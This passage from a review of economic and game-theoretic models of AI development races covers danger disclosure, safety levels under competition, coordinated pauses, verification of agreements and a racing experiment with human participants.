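| Value of reporting to A | Dangers reported by advanced laboratories | Dangers reported by other laboratories | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
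|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes in risk are small because warnings are rare. A finds a danger in only 20% of cases and usually doesn't disclose it. At a value of 7, A warns in 7.7% of all cases, and each warning raises the risk of an accident by one percentage point.

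In the first row, A's only motive is to avoid an accident that would harm A itself. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce risk under this condition, because A would not pay to issue a warning if it expected the rival's haste to add more danger than the defenders removed. This guarantee no longer holds if a warning also brings A publicity or a subsidy, since A may then gain from a warning that makes an accident more likely.

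A modest subsidy can still help by prompting A to give warnings it would otherwise have withheld. The best subsidy is 1.725, shown in the second row. Above that, the extra pursuit reduces safety more than the extra warnings improve it. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, which Bobtcheff also worked on, similarly finds that when firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project, a moderate subsidy for disclosure is best for welfare, and policies that push every firm to disclose may backfire.

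In the first three rows, a warning always leaves B 60% sure that A is advanced. A larger subsidy encourages more of the advanced laboratories to issue warnings, but B then hurries more often, so some of them go back to staying silent until the mix of laboratories issuing warnings is the same as before. A regulator who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and the kinds of laboratory that issued them would see no change, and could easily miss the growing competition.

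Compulsory publication would do worse in this example, raising overall accident risk by 0.2 percentage points. If developers had to publish every danger, B would be 70% sure after a warning and would always hurry.

If reporting is worth very little to A, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody issues warnings, because B would take any warning as proof that A was advanced. Ding considers this outcome unstable because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from issuing a warning, so B should take an unexpected one as a sign that A is less advanced.

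### Confidential reports

A laboratory could instead tell defenders about the danger without telling its rival. Ding adds this option to the case where a public warning is worth 4. The confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 percentage points rather than 3 and is worth 3.75 to A.

A public warning now raises A's payoff by only 0.25 more than a confidential one, while pursuit lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3. An advanced laboratory therefore prefers to go public only if the chance of pursuit is below 0.25 divided by 3, or 8.3%. If B pursued more often than that, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially, and B would have no reason to react to public warnings. If B pursued less often, all advanced laboratories would go public, and B would want to pursue every time. B therefore ends up pursuing after 8.3% of public warnings, down from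 60.6%.

About a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose the confidential channel. Reporting also rises overall, with advanced laboratories reporting 31% of the dangers they find and other laboratories reporting 33%. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times the reduction from public warnings alone.

These gains depend on secrecy, which may be hard to keep. In the model, B never learns of a confidential report, but in practice a rumour may be enough to prompt a rival to pursue the same result. OpenAI, for example, began its work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing that others had made a breakthrough.

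The most important omission in Ding's model is that real announcements also report capability directly. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview came with benchmark results. Ding excludes such information to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that there is no confidential channel, a report is worth 4, and any warning also reveals whether A is advanced. B would then always hurry after a warning from an advanced laboratory and never after one from a less advanced laboratory. Advanced laboratories would report only 8% of the dangers they found, down from 18%, and each of their warnings would raise accident risk by one percentage point. Less advanced laboratories would report 33%, and each of their warnings would lower the risk by three percentage points. Overall risk would fall by 0.048 percentage points, twice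 as much as when warnings reveal only the danger, but almost all of the useful warnings would come from the laboratories that were behind.

The model also assumes that B can still catch up. If it could not, news of A's progress would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to disclose their findings than less advanced ones. All the figures are illustrative, and there is no good estimate of how often real laboratories withhold such findings. Ding suggests that an oversight body could find out by requiring laboratories to submit confidential logs of their safety tests and comparing the logs with the warnings the laboratories publish.

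## Models of safety: how the size of the lead changes the risks developers take

In Ding's model, a rival that hurries raises the chance of an accident by a fixed amount. In other models, each developer chooses how much risk to run, knowing that it may lose the race if it is cautious. The results of these models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. The difference matters because imitation turns lopsided races into close ones.

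### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers its score by one unit. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

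A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.4, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.8. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If it chooses a safety level of 0.75, its score is 0.25, and the follower could match that only by cutting its own safety to 0.15. Winning that way would be worth 0.15 to the follower. Losing is worth the same, because the leader succeeds with probability 0.75 and its success is worth 0.2 to the follower. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

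Now suppose the follower copies much of the leader's work and raises its capability to 0.8. If the leader kept its safety at 0.75, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.55, and overtaking would be worth far more to it than losing. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster to 75%.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This race would have been completely safe with a lead of 0.8, or with an enmity of 0.2 even after the follower had closed most of the gap.

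Catching up partway also hurts the follower. Its expected payoff drops from 0.15 to 0.05, because it still loses the race and the winner's AI is now more dangerous. It has a reason to narrow the gap only if it hopes to take the lead.

The leader in this model understands the danger and uses its lead to reduce that danger. A real developer that thought the danger was small might spend a long lead on something else.

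### Why it can be safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows every team's capability. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so a high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas.

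| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In the model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Each of two such teams has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, but disaster becomes more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When µ is at least twice the enmity, the cut isn't worth making.

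A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. A weak team wins only when its rivals are also weak, which is rare if µ is high. When all capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever the next team is close behind, and two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones. Full knowledge is therefore more dangerous in most of the table. At low enmity and low µ, full knowledge is safer, because teams that can see a wide gap stop worrying about each other.

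Adding teams raises the danger when all capabilities are known, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. It also raises the danger when no capabilities are known. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ. If µ is 10, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the winner among five is less likely to have low capability.

A visible breakthrough brings a race closer to the condition in which every team knows every team's position. In this model, the breakthrough makes the race safer if it reveals a long lead and more dangerous if it reveals a short one. Unlike the firms in Song and Zhao's model, the teams can't choose what to reveal.

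### When luck can decide the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest advantage guarantees victory, so a team in a close race gains a lot from a small cut in safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of two competing states, decisiveness, m, sets how much a better score improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

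Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners improves the odds of winning by less. Decisiveness also determines whether it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it is more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, states that can see a wide gap between them become much more careful, and this outweighs the recklessness of states that see they are close. States that know only their own capability cannot be sure that the gap is wide, so their caution increases more slowly as luck becomes more important.

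Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive if the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less decisive if developers must search widely for an idea that works. If larger versions of today's models are enough to reach AGI, the race is probably more decisive and more dangerous. A breakthrough may have the same effect by showing everyone which approach works.

The 2023 model can also include the loser's precautions, which would matter if several companies deployed powerful systems at about the same time. This makes each state less careful, because its own caution reduces its performance while the benefit depends partly on what its rival does. Suppose enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the loser's precautions account for half of overall safety. Each state then chooses 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions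 mattered, except in races where it would have chosen the maximum of 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States didn't know the true number and quickly built up its own force. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode fits the idea that a state will keep racing if it thinks it is behind but can't be sure by how much. But it provides little evidence about whether the Americans built their missiles less safely.

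### Laggards who still have a chance

Developers in these two models choose their safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can instead wait for their knowledge to improve. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has a fixed chance of moving up one. At the highest level, there is no risk. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival time to win.

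A state that is behind must weigh a likely defeat against a dangerous gamble. In a simplified model, it is certain to lose if it waits. Its loss is 1 in a disaster, e (its enmity, which is less than 1) if its rival wins, and 0 if it wins. It gambles if e × its chance of winning is greater than (1 − e) × the chance of disaster. With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, it gambles if e is above 0.4. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5%, with the same chance of disaster, it gambles only if e is above 0.8.

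If the lagging state catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at less risk, because it understands the technology better. A tie can then be safer than a gap, the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result for a race in which everyone's capability is known. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a fair chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up and both states deploy.

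A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the laggard never acts on its threat to overtake when capabilities are known, so all the danger comes from the leader's efforts to stay ahead.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and they deploy the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster. Once the risk is below 17%, reducing it further only lowers that chance. These figures assume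 that the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so real rivals could do worse.

### More firms, or more resources for each firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its staff and computing power between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. In the model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

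Suppose the race to AGI is a lottery in which the industry devotes 100 units of resources to speed, and each firm's chance of being first is its share of the total. A firm with no rivals gains nothing from an extra unit, since it is already certain to win. One of two equal firms gains about half a percentage point, and one of four gains about three quarters of a point. A smaller firm also has less reason to spend on its own safety, because it is less likely to be the one that builds AGI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a related model to divide the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize.

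Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above it, firms expect to lose but race anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

In a hypothetical case, the first firm to reach AGI gains 10 and the others gain nothing, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 10. With two firms equally likely to win, each expects 0.7 × 5 − 3 = 0.5. With three, each expects about −0.7. A firm that drops out while the others continue expects −3, so each does better by staying in, even though all three would be better off if none of them raced.

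The firm faces the expected loss of 3 whether it stays or leaves. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, staying would still be better by the same amount. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy. The result in the example holds only because the chance of catastrophe is 30% whether or not the firm takes part. A firm whose withdrawal made the race noticeably safer would have a reason to leave.

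In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, firms put some of the extra resources into safety, which lowers the chance that AGI will be catastrophic once it arrives. Above it, extra resources raise that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and an industry with two firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It is hard to say whether the real industry is above or below the critical size, because that depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be.

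A year earlier, one of the three economists had published a model in which extra competitors can reduce the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions. A player that is more careful than the least careful one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match. All players therefore end up with equal restrictions, even if they value winning differently. The player that values winning most determines how tight those restrictions can be, because it has the most to gain from loosening its own further.

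Two rivals can be the worst case, because extra players reduce the temptation to break away. With more players, a slight advantage adds less to each one's chance of winning. Loosening restrictions by a given percentage improves that chance in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many there are.

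Polborn's condition for an equilibrium, however, implies that a third player reduces the pressure only if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against surviving but losing the race. If the gain is larger, a third player increases the pressure. The model also assumes that players settle on the safest equilibrium, although complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too.

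### How near the goal is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well for others. The race has many rounds, each with a small reward, and a large prize for whoever finishes first. Safe players take precautions that reduce their earnings in every round. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move s times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and they lose a round's reward if they are caught. Some players start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

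If the goal is near, the final prize matters far more than the rewards along the way. Two unsafe players reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. The pair is better off being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But players who behave alike split the prize, while an unsafe player takes all of it from a safe opponent. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s).

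If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players choose safety without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe, so regulation would help. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that everyone gains from speed and that enforcing safety would reduce welfare. But welfare here means the players' average payoff, and a regulator who also counted harm to the public would want safety at much lower levels of risk.

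If the goal is distant, the reward in each round matters more than the final prize. Safe strategies do well when the chance of a setback, or of being caught, is high enough. In some cases players are more cautious than is good for them. News that makes AGI look close could therefore make developers less careful even if nobody's position in the race has changed.

### Where the models part ways

| Model | Result | Assumption that drives it |
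|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A shorter known lead is more dangerous | The best score always wins, and only the winner's safety counts |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Openness is safer unless the race is very decisive | Luck can outweigh a small lead |
| Stafford and colleagues | A tie can be safer than a gap | Waiting makes the technology safer, and a laggard can win from behind |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms are more dangerous | Firms divide a fixed pool between speed and safety |
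| Polborn | More players can be safer | The least careful player sets the risk for all |
| Han and colleagues | A near goal can favour unsafe players | Unsafe players move faster, and players copy success |

The models disagree about whether the race becomes safer when a rival copies a breakthrough, because they differ on what the rival would have done if it had stayed behind. Catching up makes the race more dangerous if the rival would otherwise have given up or waited, but may make it safer if the rival would have gambled on technology it barely understood. The first three models all include enmity, and in each of them a developer takes less risk the less it minds losing to a particular rival.

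All six models assume that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. Rendall and colleagues assert that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) questions this, arguing that safety work is hard to separate from improvements in product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident.

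Armstrong and colleagues' model can be changed so that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, because safety work also improves the product. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%. Doubling the lead in the original model would reduce the risk by the same amount.

But safety work probably overlaps least with product quality when it addresses the disasters in these models. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up and may switch to a better one, but they can't tell that a company has skipped research into a catastrophe that has never happened. The paper on insurance argues that frontier companies neglect this kind of forward-looking research.

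## Models of restraint: whether rivals can slow down together

In most of those models, developers decide how carefully to race. Real developers could also slow down or stop, and some say they would if others did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask what coordination would require.

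### Why firms that can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the frontier further risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning.

A firm deciding whether to continue compares the growth in its profits with the hazard rate of disaster. Suppose continuing raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year, and the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and doubles annually. After about 2.3 years the hazard rate reaches 50%, and continuing further is not worth the risk even for a firm whose rival has stopped.

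If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm left racing alone would stop right away, because whichever firm stops first there knows that the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this point is the furthest the technology can go in any equilibrium.

Competition still makes the firms go too far, because each ignores the harm its progress does to the other's profits. Two firms acting as one would count only the net gain of 25% a year and would stop after 1.3 years, a year earlier than they would as competitors.

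A breakthrough can lead the firms to develop the technology further if it makes doing so more profitable, or to stop sooner if it reveals more danger. But if the technology stays dangerous after development ends, revealing more danger can make them race for longer. Stopping then only keeps the risk from growing, and firms that already face a high risk have less to protect.

The argument also assumes that stopping is permanent. If firms could start again, the threat of doing so might help them stop earlier, or it might prolong the race.

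### Slow detection and low trust

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still making progress. If the delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms would already prefer a joint stop. Each would rather stop second, but they always stop eventually unless the average delay is more than 15 years, assuming the rates are annual. A breakthrough that raised profit growth from 50% to 80% a year would lower that threshold to less than six years.

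Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average detection delay of two years, the same example has three zones:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, nobody ever stops.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever. Both are equilibria.
- Above 17%, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%.

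The thresholds are this low because, in the example, a joint stop is worth ten years of current profits, while endless racing is worth only 1.2 years.

Faster detection can at first make restraint harder. When two firms are due to stop together, either can keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. The faster the proof arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it. But if both firms wait, neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will then soon notice and follow.

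The table shows this for firms that see about an 8% chance that their rival is rational. Stopping without proof costs such a firm an expected 0.40 years of profits, because the rival may never stop. The firm stops without proof only if the benefit exceeds that cost.

| Average delay | Benefit of stopping together over waiting for proof | Benefit of stopping first over racing forever | Equilibria |
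|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.49 | 0.08 | A joint stop or endless racing |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.29 | Endless racing only |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 0.42 | Restraint is possible again if one firm stops first |

Even in the last row, the model allows up to a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever. Monitoring is therefore a weak substitute for trust in this example. The model fixes the starting level of trust, but a surprise breakthrough by a rival that had promised to slow down would probably lower trust and could push the firms into the zone where neither stops.

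### Pacing along a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which followed calls in 2026 to pace AI development, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster until safety research catches up, even if they pause.

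Firms following the racing strategy never slow down. Under the pacing strategy, a leader may wait for its rival, and tied firms advance together with the safety threshold. Tied firms pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it.

Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by 50% and lowers its rival's by 25%. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the hazard rate is constant above the threshold. The table shows the value of each course, in years of current profits, to a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold.

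| Hazard rate above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium strategies | Longest hidden lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5.7 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 15% a year | 5.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 1.2 years |
| 20% a year | 5.7 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | 4.5 years |
| 30% a year | 5.7 | 2.9 | Pacing | Any |

The boundaries between the three regions are at 12.5% and 25%. Between them, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone, because a rival committed to racing would catch up and keep going. Above 25%, the leading firm gains by slowing for a while even against such a rival.

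Faster safety research favours pacing because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 90% of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and a hazard rate of 10% would support pacing rather than racing.

The last column of the table concerns internal models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model, and it affects profits and risk, only once it is deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret for the whole lag, and a longer lag makes this more tempting. With a lag of one year, the firm would build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival could respond, and it would keep that lead afterwards.

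If there is any lag, racing together also remains an equilibrium, even at a hazard rate of 30%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. Earlier visibility has no downside in their model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because neither firm suspects that the other cannot stop.

A large breakthrough can end restraint by taking capability so far above the threshold that safety research would need too long to catch up. At a hazard rate of 20%, two tied firms will pause if catching up takes less than about 15 months. If it takes longer, they race, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the risk until the research caught up. A leader may likewise wait after a small jump, but it races forever after a large enough one.

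### Whether a shared catastrophe deters rivals

*Racing to Ruin* relies on each firm expecting its rival to stop too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each side instead expects that if it does not deploy AGI first, its rival will. The first to deploy pays a cost, and wins a prize if the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both sides suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 8, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12. The other side expects −20, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each side would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

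With these numbers, the rivals rush to deploy whenever the prize is above 10, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is above 35. The paper calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from the catastrophe widens this region, because the upper limit rises to 60 while the lower limit stays at 10.

Concern about safety can intensify the race. If one side puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with its own AI and 30% with its rival's, it would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

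A breakthrough that raised the expected prize from 5 to 20 would set off the rush. A smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop it, because the size of the shared loss does not affect the decision to rush. Better verification makes the rivals less likely to rush while both are visibly far from deployment, but when one gets close, the other may deploy an unsafe system first.

The paper proposes making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, or guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In the paper's example, the loser's share would have to be about 42% to delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for both sides together.

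The conclusion holds only because a joint pause is not an option and holding back does nothing to reduce the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that restraint reduces the danger. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins this way has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1. Losing control harms both states, and the harm can be greater than 1.

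A moratorium is in each state's interest if this cost is high enough. The paper's formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part. Both race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A breakthrough that creates a lead can undo such a pause. Suppose the cost is 2, which is high enough that equal states could keep to a moratorium, and a breakthrough then gives one state a 90% chance of winning. The leader is willing to pause, but the trailing state can raise its chance from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader waits. It will race unless the cost is above about 3.7.

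Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. When the two states are evenly matched, halving their measure of uncertainty doubles the cost needed to sustain a moratorium, from about 0.8 to 1.6. News that superintelligence is feasible would then leave less room for a pause. However, one of the two states always wins in their equations, so the measure reflects how much luck determines the winner rather than the chance that neither state can succeed.

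They argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but not that any government rates the cost above the value of winning. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

### How long an agreement can last

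Even if two states want a pause, each needs enough time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how this time changes during a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader. Less knowledge spreads as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that had halted.

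If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays fixed, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme launched at the start of the pause would reach the leader's level in 12 months. One launched after a year would need 8.6 months, and one launched after two years would need 5.7.

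Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every case. In Gan's illustration, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the race resumes. With these values, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive.

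As the time to respond shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive and expensive monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating, and the agreement fails. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months.

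Rivals with similar computing power have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

Gan does not model a breakthrough during the pause, but the effect of one kind can be calculated from the model. If the follower secretly found a way to double the speed of its own research, the time it needed to catch up at the start of the pause would drop from 12 months to 8.6, as if the pause had already lasted a year. The agreement would then fail after about 7 months instead of 18.9. Inspectors who counted only chips would not know that they had less time.

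All these dates depend on illustrative values and on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the final milestone first.

Greater danger does not always help rivals slow down either. In the model's scenario, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its threat to restart the race would therefore not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, but the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

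### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes that the leader share some of its older discoveries if the laggard gives up pursuing transformative AI, the paper's term for a breakthrough that changes the whole contest. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

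The leader secures first place, and the laggard gains useful technology without paying for the research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new systems and the laggard receives designs that have already worked.

Payments would not have the same effect as sharing technology. A laggard that accepted money and stopped research would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

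The size of the gap that allows a deal depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any sharing. If they are worth more, then without a deal the laggard will race no matter how far behind it is, and a leader that is far ahead may see no need to offer one. The gap must then be neither too small nor too large for a deal to work. In one high-stakes example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead, because at a gap of one the laggard prefers to try to overtake, and at three or more the leader prefers to keep its discoveries and race.

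Discoveries arrive one at a time in this model, so a normal advance does not break the deal, but a sudden jump could. A leader that went from two discoveries ahead to five would have little to fear from a race and a strong reason to stop sharing. If the laggard made a breakthrough that cut the gap to one, the laggard would be the side tempted to leave. Higher stakes from transformative AI can help keep the deal together, because a leader with more to lose will give up more to avoid even a small chance of defeat.

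Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Civilian help cannot fully explain this restraint, since many of the countries that have not built weapons also rely on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Critics also argue that such help has spread knowledge useful for weapons. This objection may be stronger for AI, because older discoveries about general-purpose models could help a laggard build the technology it had agreed to give up.

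## Experiments and role-play exercises with people and language models

Models of safety and restraint assume that developers work out their best response to a rival. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when they are ahead, behind or level. Role-play exercises allow moves that simple experimental games leave out, such as negotiating a treaty, but their organisers control much less of what happens.

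### A race between safe and unsafe work

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe work, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who got further won 100 points, worth £2, and they split the prize if they tied.

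Unsafe work also earned slightly more in every round, but a winner who had worked unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had worked unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30% chance. Losers kept their small earnings from each round and faced no risk.

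For players who make the same choice in every round, these rules imply the following average winnings, in points.

| Cap on the risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
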